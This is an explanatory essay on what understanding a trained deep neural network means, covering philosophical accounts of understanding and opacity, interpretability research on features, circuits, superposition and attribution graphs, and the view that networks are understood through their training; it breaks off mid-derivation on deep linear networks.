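# What it means to understand a trained deep neural network

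## What is known about a trained network, and what understanding would add

A deep neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Such networks recognise images, forecast the weather and produce the text of chatbots. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers in it, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs come close to the desired ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The makers of a finished network can read every number in it and repeat every step of the calculation, but most of them would still say that they do not understand how it works.

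Whether anyone can close that gap depends partly on what would count as closing it, and on this researchers disagree.

### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which combines several input numbers into a single output number. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

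Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1. For the inputs 3 and 2, the sum is (0.5 × 3) + (−1 × 2) + 1 = 0.5, and the neuron outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 4, the sum falls to −1.5 and the neuron outputs 0. A neuron's output for a particular input is called its activation.

A layer is a row of neurons that work side by side, each with its own weights, and the next layer takes their activations as its inputs. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes the whole network as one nested formula, which for two layers comes to

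f(x) = σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

where x is the input, each W is a table of weights, each b a list of biases and each σ the fixed function. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. The language models behind chatbots use an arrangement called the transformer, in which every layer has one part that moves information between words and another part, the MLP layer, that consists of neurons like the one above. Both parts read from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results to it.

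Training usually starts from random weights. The program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one and computes the loss, a measure of the network's error. Suppose the neuron above should have given 1 for the inputs 3 and 2. With the squared difference as the loss, the loss is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The program uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.53 and −0.98 and the bias becomes 1.01. The output rises to 0.64 and the loss drops to about 0.13. This procedure is gradient descent, and the method for calculating each weight's effect on the loss across all layers is backpropagation. After many such steps, engineers try the network on test data, which are examples not used in training.

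The makers know the architecture (how many layers and neurons there are, and how they connect), the training code, every weight, and every activation on any input they try. For networks built with ReLU, they also know the general shape of the function the network computes. As Freeborn explains, such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and acts as a linear formula inside each one. Freeborn trained a small network, with two inner layers of 24 neurons each, on 262,144 points from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The network's version of the landscape is made of flat facets.

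None of this explains why these particular weights produce this behaviour. It doesn't show, for example, what in a photograph leads to the answer "cat", or whether the same process will still work on photographs of a new sort. The neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli (2015), quoted in Chirimuuta (2018), *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, reviewed what researchers know about an artificial network, including its wiring and entire training history, and concluded that "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us". The physicist Steven Weinberg, cited in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, made a similar point about water. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass would produce a "mountain of computer tape", in which it would be hard to find turbulence or temperature.

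### Knowledge, explanation and understanding

Philosophers distinguish understanding from knowing a fact and from having an explanation of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021), a person can gain knowledge easily and in isolation. She can know that it is raining by opening her eyes, while knowing next to nothing about why it rains. An explanation adds a reason, but a person can have an explanation and still lack understanding. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides knows the cause, but, as the philosopher Duncan Pritchard points out, she will probably keep asking questions until she sees how the pull produces the tides.

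She wants a grasp of how things depend on one another, and the usual sign of it is the ability to handle changed cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate which other parts a change in one part will affect. Alison Hills, another philosopher, has turned this into a list of abilities, which Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), adopts as one guide to what understanding requires. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation, restate it in her own words and draw the right conclusion from it, and can do the same for similar but not identical cases.

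By this test, the single neuron above is easy to understand. Anyone can see without redoing the sum that raising the second input lowers the output, and that once the output reaches zero, raising that input further changes nothing. Nobody can foresee the effects of changes in this way for a network with billions of weights. The network's owner can still answer any question about a changed case by changing the input and running the network again. Beisbart doubts that this amounts to understanding when scientists use a network to draw inferences about the weather or some other part of the world, because the ability then belongs to the human and the computer together. The same doubt applies to questions about the network itself. Someone who has to run the program to learn each answer has a useful way of finding things out, but does not yet see what depends on what.

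Kareem Khalifa calls the mental abilities that understanding requires "especially unspecial", because scientists already use them whenever they test one explanation against another. If he is right, understanding a network means having more and better ordinary knowledge about it. Whether or not he is right, questions about changed cases are a good test of understanding, and a better one than the feeling of having understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong.

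Understanding also comes in degrees. According to Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, it varies with how well a person grasps a theory of the subject, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. A researcher might have a correct account of one small piece of a network, or a rough account of the whole that fails on unusual inputs. The common remark that nobody understands large networks is best read as a claim that people understand them only a little.

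### Epistemic opacity

The standard term for this difficulty, "epistemic opacity", comes from Humphreys's work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for judging the result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations are essentially opaque because they perform too many calculations, too fast, for any person or group to follow.

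Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition does not specify which elements are relevant. If they are large chunks of the computation, there are few enough for a scientist to know, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions and multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. He proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

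That version suits neural networks better, and a comparison from Beisbart's 2025 paper shows why. Nobody can check either a conventional weather simulation or a neural network by hand. But scientists know what is in the simulation because they wrote the laws of fluid motion into it. No one wrote such laws into an ordinary weather network, and no one can say offhand whether it has learned anything like them. Beisbart argues that people lack an informative description of the network's work at a level above its neurons and weights, and checking its calculations faster or for longer would not provide one.

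### Understanding a network and using it to understand the world

A doctor may care much more about understanding a disease than about how a network works. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) distinguishes explaining a model from using it to understand something else, and argues that a model can help us understand the world even if we don't understand the model.

Sullivan starts with a much simpler model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated. Whether the model is run with coins or in computer code makes no difference to what it can teach about segregation, and nobody needs to trace the path of an individual coin. But learning about segregation from the model does require evidence that real people move house for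 such reasons. Without it, the model shows only how segregation could come about. Sullivan calls the shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty".

She then compares three networks that are, in her judgement, equally opaque:

- Deep Patient predicts illnesses from medical records. Researchers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 conditions, where it raised accuracy by 15%. "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work", said Joel Dudley, one of its makers. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for that routinely, which suggests that it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
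- A network that classifies photographs of moles rests on a firmer link, since dermatologists already know that the look of a mole bears on whether it is cancerous. (Its training images showed mostly white skin, so this holds only for some patients.)
- A third network guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Shown five pictures of each person, it picked correctly between a gay and a straight man 91% of the time, and 83% of the time for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but by their own account the network also relied on grooming and on habits of posing.

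Sullivan's cases are equally opaque but differ in understanding, so Sullivan concludes that the link makes the difference. However, a comparison that holds opacity fixed can show only that the link matters, not that opacity doesn't.

Beisbart argues the same point using a stricter notion of understanding. To understand why something happened, he says, a person must have a correct explanation of it, accept that explanation, be justified in accepting it and be able to reason with it. He applies this to a set of 32 weather networks, built with almost no meteorology, whose forecasts were nearly as good as those of a leading conventional model. (Later networks have done better than conventional models.) A scientist who sees a storm in the output can say that the later weather depends on the earlier weather in whatever way the network computes, but she cannot point to a law, cause or mechanism.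 The network may contain one, but she cannot tell. A strong link between the network and the weather does not help her, because a network can track correlations in the world very accurately without containing an explanation of them.

In an apparent counterexample, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network's design.

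He still concedes a good deal to Sullivan. Running a trained model many times with altered inputs can help identify a cause. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with a model of the Earth's temperature (a machine-learning model of another type), which reproduced the observed warming only when they included the human contribution. The method requires hardly any knowledge of the model's internals, but it does require confidence that no important cause is missing from the data. Sullivan seems right that an opaque network can advance understanding of the world, and Beisbart seems right that its predictions still need explaining. Examining the network's internals would not remove the need for outside evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that even a well-established mechanism inside a model reveals something about the world only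 with support from beyond the model.

None of this improves our understanding of the network itself. Sullivan does not claim that it does, and she accepts that black boxes can hinder understanding of how a model works.

### Four views of understanding the network itself

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal mechanisms of networks, hold that people understand a network when they know its parts: its neurons, the properties of the input that it represents (its features), and the connected groups of these that carry out part of the computation (its circuits). Others, including Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, hold that understanding a network means knowing how people made it and what it cannot do. On a third view, people understand a network when they can state the algorithm it runs, as one can state the rules of long division without describing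 how a brain carries them out. On a fourth view, what counts as understanding depends on its purpose, so what suffices for repairing a network may not suffice for trusting it. This view draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt's idea that a theory is intelligible only relative to the skills of the people who use it.

Three of these have long histories, judging by Barez and colleagues' account. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what certain networks could not represent. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons can come to encode recognisable features, and in the 1990s other researchers extracted simple rule-following machines from trained networks.

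A person can hold more than one of these views. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), for example, treats the study of learned mechanisms and the study of how training produces them as complementary. But the views differ on several questions that evidence can inform. One is whether single neurons are meaningful on their own or the meaningful units are something else. Another is whether a large network is compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than its list of weights could preserve its performance. If it isn't, there may be no algorithm short enough for a person to hold in mind. Researchers also disagree about how to tell a faithful explanation, which matches what the network computes, from one that only sounds plausible. They also disagree about whether the understanding must belong to a single person, a research community, or people working with AI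 systems.

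## The view that a network is understood through its parts

Neuroscientists argued about a version of this view long before anyone applied it to artificial networks. In 1972 Horace Barlow, a British vision researcher, proposed a "neuron doctrine" of five "speculative dogmas", reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. The first holds that a description of a single nerve cell's activity, its influence on other cells and its response to theirs is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". Barlow also proposed that perception depends on a small selection of high-level neurons, each corresponding to a pattern of events about as complex as the events a word stands for.

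David Marr, who also worked on vision, agreed that perception must depend on the cells, since nothing else in the brain monitors their activity. But he objected that the doctrine leaves out what he called the computational theory, an account of what problem the cells are solving. A full inventory of cells and connections could still lack this account.

This view can be tested more fairly on an artificial network than on a brain, because researchers can read every connection and repeat any experiment exactly. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reduced the task to two difficult steps, correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The order matters because a weight of 0.8 between two unlabelled neurons is like a line of code that multiplies one unnamed variable by 0.8 and adds it to another. Once someone knows that the first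 neuron responds to wheels and the second to cars, the weight makes sense, because wheels are evidence of a car.

### Features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned this plan into three claims about networks in general. They modelled these on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about living cells in 1839. The last of Schwann's claims proved badly wrong, and they accepted that their own might be wrong too.

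"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claims, first, that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted mix of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. A single neuron is the simplest case. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand as rigorously as features. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

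Most of their evidence comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and their clearest example is its curve-detecting circuit. InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every position in the image, using the same weights. One early layer contains neurons that respond to simple curves, each at a particular angle. A neuron in the next layer responds more cleanly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. It takes input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions, so 25 weights connect it to each early curve neuron.

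For an early neuron that responds most strongly to the same angle, the large positive weights in this grid form an arc. The later neuron's sum therefore rises when the early neuron is active at successive points along the arc, as happens when a curve runs through that part of the image. Away from the arc, the weights are zero or slightly negative. Early neurons that respond most strongly to the opposite angle have negative weights along the arc, so a curve bending the opposite way lowers the sum, and ReLU turns a negative sum into an output of zero. Other neurons in the later layer respond to curves at other angles, and their weights form the same pattern, rotated to match. The next layer combines these curve neurons into detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

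That account is specific enough to build a working copy from. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. Their artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles in approximately the same way as the original neurons. This is good evidence of understanding, because they could not have chosen the right weights if they had merely felt that they understood.

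The label "curve detector" is less exact than the circuit suggests. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one such neuron. Images that activated it strongly nearly always contained a curve at the right angle. But strong activations are very rare, and across the whole dataset, most images that he would class as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. Clear and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the neuron's average output. Cammarata and his colleagues attribute much of the rest to labelling mistakes, because closer inspection revealed faint curves that he had missed. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" therefore seems a fair but approximate description of what the neuron does.

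More complicated circuits were readable too. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that suppress each other, then combines them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues had expected a mess and were surprised to find the circuit so orderly.

"Zoom In" gives much less evidence for universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks. It reports curve neurons in four networks of different design, and also neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, but it calls this evidence anecdotal. Universality matters mainly because it affects how much work it would take to understand networks. If the claim holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on each new network. Otherwise, they would have to study a few important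 networks one by one and hope those networks were not replaced too soon.

### Why researchers turned from neurons to learned features

The plan requires each neuron to have one meaning, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can consider them separately. Neurons with one clear meaning seem to be especially rare in large language models.

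One neuron in InceptionV1 responds only to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Since the network already had a neuron for cars alone, the mixing can't be due to difficulty in telling cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network mixes the features to save neurons, and that this works because cars and dogs seldom appear together. They called this superposition.

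Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this could work in networks small enough to analyse completely. Their network has to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original. It computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W assigns each feature a direction in the smaller space, Wᵀ reads each feature back by measuring how far the stored numbers point in its direction, and b is a bias. Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is store as many features as it has dimensions and drop the rest.

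With the ReLU, it can do better. Suppose it has to store five features in two dimensions and spaces their directions evenly, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, its own reading is 1. Every other feature's reading is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active one, which is 0.31 for the two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. These unwanted readings are called interference. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative readings, leaving only the active feature, at 0.69. Slightly longer directions can restore it to full strength.

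Now suppose two non-neighbouring features, at 0 and 144 degrees, are active at once. The reading for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The feature between them, at 72 degrees, has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, even though it is inactive.

| Direction of feature | Reading with only 0° active | After bias and ReLU | Reading with 0° and 144° active | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
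| 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The bias and the ReLU remove both real features and leave the false one. A better way of reading the stored numbers would not help, because the two active directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along the third. The numbers are the same as if only the third feature had been active, at a strength of 0.62.

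So the scheme helps only when features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. Elhage and colleagues found that when every feature was always present, the trained network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. When features were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

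Superposition is far more useful in real layers, which have thousands of dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If large networks exploit this, researchers need to look for meaning in directions rather than in individual neurons, and they need a way to find those directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in small networks trained on artificial data, and they said it was very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks.

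### Finding the features with a second network

The most widely used way to look for these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has a long list of candidate features, usually many more than the layer has neurons. For a list of activations x, it computes a strength for each feature and then tries to rebuild x from the features:

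f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f is the list of strengths, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, and it pushes the autoencoder to lose as little as possible. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, so it favours explanations that use few of them. The number λ, which the researchers choose, sets the balance. (They also fix the length of the directions, as otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions.)

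The pentagon shows why the second term is necessary. When only the feature at 0 degrees is active, the stored numbers are (1, 0). An autoencoder with all five directions can rebuild them exactly from that feature at strength 1, or from its two neighbours at strength 1.62 each. The first term is zero in both cases, but the second is smaller for the correct answer because the strengths add up to 1 instead of 3.24. The penalty also introduces errors. With λ at 0.1, the total is lowest when the correct feature has a strength of 0.95, so even a perfect set of directions gives a slightly inaccurate reconstruction. And when the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both active, the penalty is smaller for the false feature at 72 degrees, which rebuilds the same numbers at a strength of only 0.62.

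The method applies Barlow's old proposal that the senses represent the world as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. It has also improved the account of InceptionV1. The curve neurons in the layer described above leave gaps in the range of angles. Researchers who later trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers found more curve features that fill such gaps, and they separated some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. In 2026, however, other researchers argued for going back to a network's own neurons.

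### Tracing a computation through its features

A list of features covers only the first of Olah's two steps. For the second, the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that are active while a language model processes a particular prompt, with arrows showing how they affect one another and the next word.

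To draw one, the researchers first train a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations that it receives, whereas a transcoder receives what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Its training objective again has two terms:

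Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_d‖ · a)

The first term compares the real output y of each MLP layer with the predicted output ŷ. The second penalises each feature according to its activation a and the overall size ‖W_d‖ of its effects, and c is another number the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off for large values, making a strongly active feature even stronger increases the penalty only slightly, so the penalty mainly discourages having many features active.

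The researchers then run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. They add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the MLP layers, so that the final answer matches the original model's exactly. They also hold fixed the pattern the model uses to move information between words. The input to each feature is then a simple sum. If an earlier feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a later one is 0.3, the arrow between them has a value of 0.6. A program removes the features and arrows that matter least to the answer, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

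Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, they asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

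The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The other went more directly from Dallas to Austin. To test this account, the researchers changed activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

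The researchers correctly predicted how the answer would change if an intermediate step changed, which is the kind of ability section 1 used as a test of understanding. They could not have done this by reading the model's weights one at a time. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for examining features, other groups have since reproduced the method on openly available models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

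Such successes are a minority. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that even then they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The figure is their own rough judgement, and they chose the published examples from the successes. The examples establish that particular mechanisms exist in the model, but they say little about how much of its behaviour such mechanisms explain.

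### Whether features are the right units

Some researchers, including some who build sparse autoencoders, doubt that features are the units of a network's computation. They mostly accept the weaker claim that networks represent some properties of the input as directions, because there are now many examples. They question the stronger claim that the whole computation consists of such directions and that a person can understand each direction in isolation.

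One reason for doubt is that a network could contain many quantities that look meaningless until someone understands the procedure that uses them. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times may keep a count of the repetitions. The count has a definite job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so nobody could work out its meaning from the inputs that make it large. Yet researchers label features in roughly this way, by looking at the texts on which a feature is most active.

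A network may not need a separate internal variable for everything it can be said to know. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent things tacitly, through the way it behaves as a whole. For example, a chess program may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program contains the result of the search, but it may have no single variable that stands for the reason. If much of a language model's knowledge is tacit in this way, even a complete catalogue of its features would leave that knowledge out.

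It is also difficult to decide what counts as one feature. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with room for nine features might instead learn one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Its reconstructions would be just as good, but it would hide the simple scheme the network uses. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every training example, and it would then explain nothing.

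Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found covered only some. Larger transcoders produced narrower features. They also describe features with holes, such as one for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. These holes arise when more specific features cover some of the cases instead.

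Defenders of features have a reasonable answer to part of this. They can group narrow features by hand, as in the Dallas example, or train autoencoders that learn broad and narrow features together. They can also study how the model uses a feature as well as which texts activate it. Arithmetic shows the benefit because researchers can test a feature on every pair of numbers up to 99. Ameisen and colleagues had wrongly labelled one feature as standing for sums that end in 5. The full test showed that the feature had a definite role at an earlier step in the calculation, where it responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9.

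How much the objection matters depends on what someone wants to establish. The weak version is enough to show that a model works out the state before the capital, because this requires only that the Texas features exist and that changing them changes the answer. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. That would require the strong version, and the evidence for it is poor.

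### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even if features are the right units, current methods recover them imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model by replacing the model's MLP layers with it, without error nodes. The altered model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Even so, disagreement on half the prompts shows that the transcoder's description of the model leaves out a good deal.

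The error nodes restore the right answer in a graph, but nobody can interpret them, and sometimes they hide everything of interest. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, and the researchers tried to find out how it had recognised the request. They could trace the process no further than the scrambled words, because almost everything in the graph at those words was an error node.

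The graphs have a different kind of gap because they hold fixed the movement of information between words. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the second "Sally" comes from the first, but not that the model attended to the first because it came after "Aunt". Earlier methods could explain this case, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are worse in this respect.

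A transcoder might also produce the right output through different steps from the model's own. Transcoders that write to several layers at once tend to shorten chains of steps. Researchers tested one on a small network whose true circuit they knew, and it replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps.

The main reply to these objections is that researchers can measure the losses and check the important claims on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the model and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in their graphs. The correlation was 0.72, and the predictions were fairly good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later. Baumberger's point that understanding comes in degrees applies here, because a partial account can be correct about what it covers.

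Larger transcoders alone may not close the gaps. They reproduce the model's activations more accurately, but they also split features more finely, so the person reading the graph has to recombine them.

### Where a circuit ends

The circuits that researchers find in networks don't have obvious boundaries, although the word "circuit" suggests they do. Even the curve neurons have many small connections whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain, and they set these aside because the large weights seemed to explain the main behavior.

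Researchers choose a threshold that sets how much to remove from an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph for one acronym-completion prompt at four thresholds. They scored each version for completeness, roughly the share of the influences on its features that the graph accounts for.

| Threshold | Features and other nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
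| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

This table has no point where the circuit is clearly complete and the rest clearly irrelevant. Each addition between 27 nodes and 236 accounts for a little more. The diagrams people read are smaller still, because researchers leave out parts they consider necessary but dull, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic.

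Inactive features make it harder to decide which parts belong in an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people and subjects suppress them. When the model answers a question about someone famous, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. A graph of active features omits them, but including every inactive feature would add tens of millions.

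Superposition also complicates attempts to avoid the problem by mapping the connections between all features once for all prompts. Features that share neurons have some weight between them even when they are unrelated, and Ameisen and colleagues found most of these prompt-independent connections hard to interpret.

The best reply is that a description can be useful without a natural boundary, provided that its makers state where they cut and how much they lost. The completeness score measures that loss, at least for active features, but it doesn't determine where to cut. The graph with 27 nodes may be enough to show which words supplied the letters of the acronym, but even 236 nodes would be too few to show everything that could have changed the answer.

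## The view that a network is understood through how it was made and what it cannot do

An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes can still leave out much of what shaped a single answer. In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording gave a reason to expect this. A network that recognises objects has to store what a great many things look like, and because the world is complicated, the millions of weights that store this are complicated too. The program that trains the network, however, can be under 100 lines long. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that people should try to understand a network through its architecture, objective (the loss that training reduces), learning rule and data, and should not expect a short account of the finished weights.

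### A short program and millions of weights

They argued that to understand something, a person needs a description compact enough to pass on and reason with. Three rules like "block an opponent who has two in a row" describe good play at tic-tac-toe, and anyone who learns them can see why a move is good. Go has no such short list of rules. A student can learn in a course how to write a program that trains a network to play Go, but the trained network's skill lies in a vast number of judgements about particular positions.

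They allowed that humans or other intelligent beings might yet find ways to reason about systems that aren't compact, but wrote that so far "compactness is necessary for what we would call a meaningful understanding". Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, quote this passage in a reply discussed below.

No general procedure can find the length of the shortest description of a trained network, although researchers can measure how far particular methods compress one. Lillicrap and Kording proposed a more practical test, which is whether a description at a level between the training code and the weights would let people write the network directly, without training it. Nobody can do this for a whole image classifier, but the hand-built curve detectors described in the previous section pass the test for a small part of one. This is some evidence that parts of a network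 can be described compactly even if the whole cannot.

Lillicrap and Kording reject, with good reason, the analogy with gases often used by people who expect a good intermediate description of networks. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict how a gas behaves, even though nobody can follow every molecule. Temperature is an average, and averaging works because it makes no difference which molecule is where. But a network that recognises thousands of objects holds what it has learned in the differences between its weights, and an average would erase them.

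They likewise suggested that the brain's rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than the resulting connections. Kording had earlier helped to show that neuroscientists' standard methods reveal little about a microprocessor. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* counts them among the researchers who think people can find a model intelligible without understanding all its details.

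Tal Yarkoni had taken a similar position in a 2016 talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?* He was surprised that people who understand an enormous amount about networks so often say that they understand very little, and troubled because, if they are right, there is not much hope of doing better. He advised researchers to largely avoid asking what information a network contains and to concentrate on architecture and algorithms. Yarkoni is right that the makers of networks know a lot about them. But when they say that nobody understands networks, most of them are talking about what information a network contains, which is the question he would avoid.

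Replying to Lillicrap and Kording, Ierusalem and Senin argue that describing a network by its code is like describing a brain by the laws of physics. They also reject the idea that code is easier to understand because it is short. Even if a model had only 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, they argue, people would understand the code better than the weights. A programmer who finds a mistake in the code can say what else the mistake affects and why, but an engineer who has chosen a poor architecture often can't say why it is poor.

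Lillicrap and Kording could answer that a programmer understands 10,000 lines of code through a much shorter description of what each part does, so the code is compact in the sense that matters. The point about mistakes is harder to answer, because it uses the test of changed cases from section 1. Ierusalem and Senin turn it into a standard for the whole field. They write that people will understand neural networks when someone who is told that the best model for a task has 100 layers can reply that 101 would be better. That standard is demanding, and most of science would fail their general version, which allows no surprises at any level of description. But it is fair to ask for predictions like the one about layers from anyone who recommends studying architectures and learning rules, because such study should make the effects of design choices predictable.

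### A network whose training can be solved exactly

The best example of a successful prediction concerns deep linear networks, which have layers of weights but leave out the fixed function, such as ReLU, that normally follows each layer. With two layers, such a network computes W₂W₁x. Multiplying the two tables of weights gives a single table, so a one-layer network could compute the same things. But the second layer changes how the network learns, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

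They begin by breaking the relation between inputs and desired outputs into separate patterns, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each pattern has a strength, s, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data. In a later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), they give the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern separates the animals from the plants. Weaker patterns separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

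In effect, each pattern passes through two weights in a row, one in each layer. The product of the two, a, measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and training is complete when a = s. Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other weight and to the remaining error, s − a. If the two weights start out equal, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

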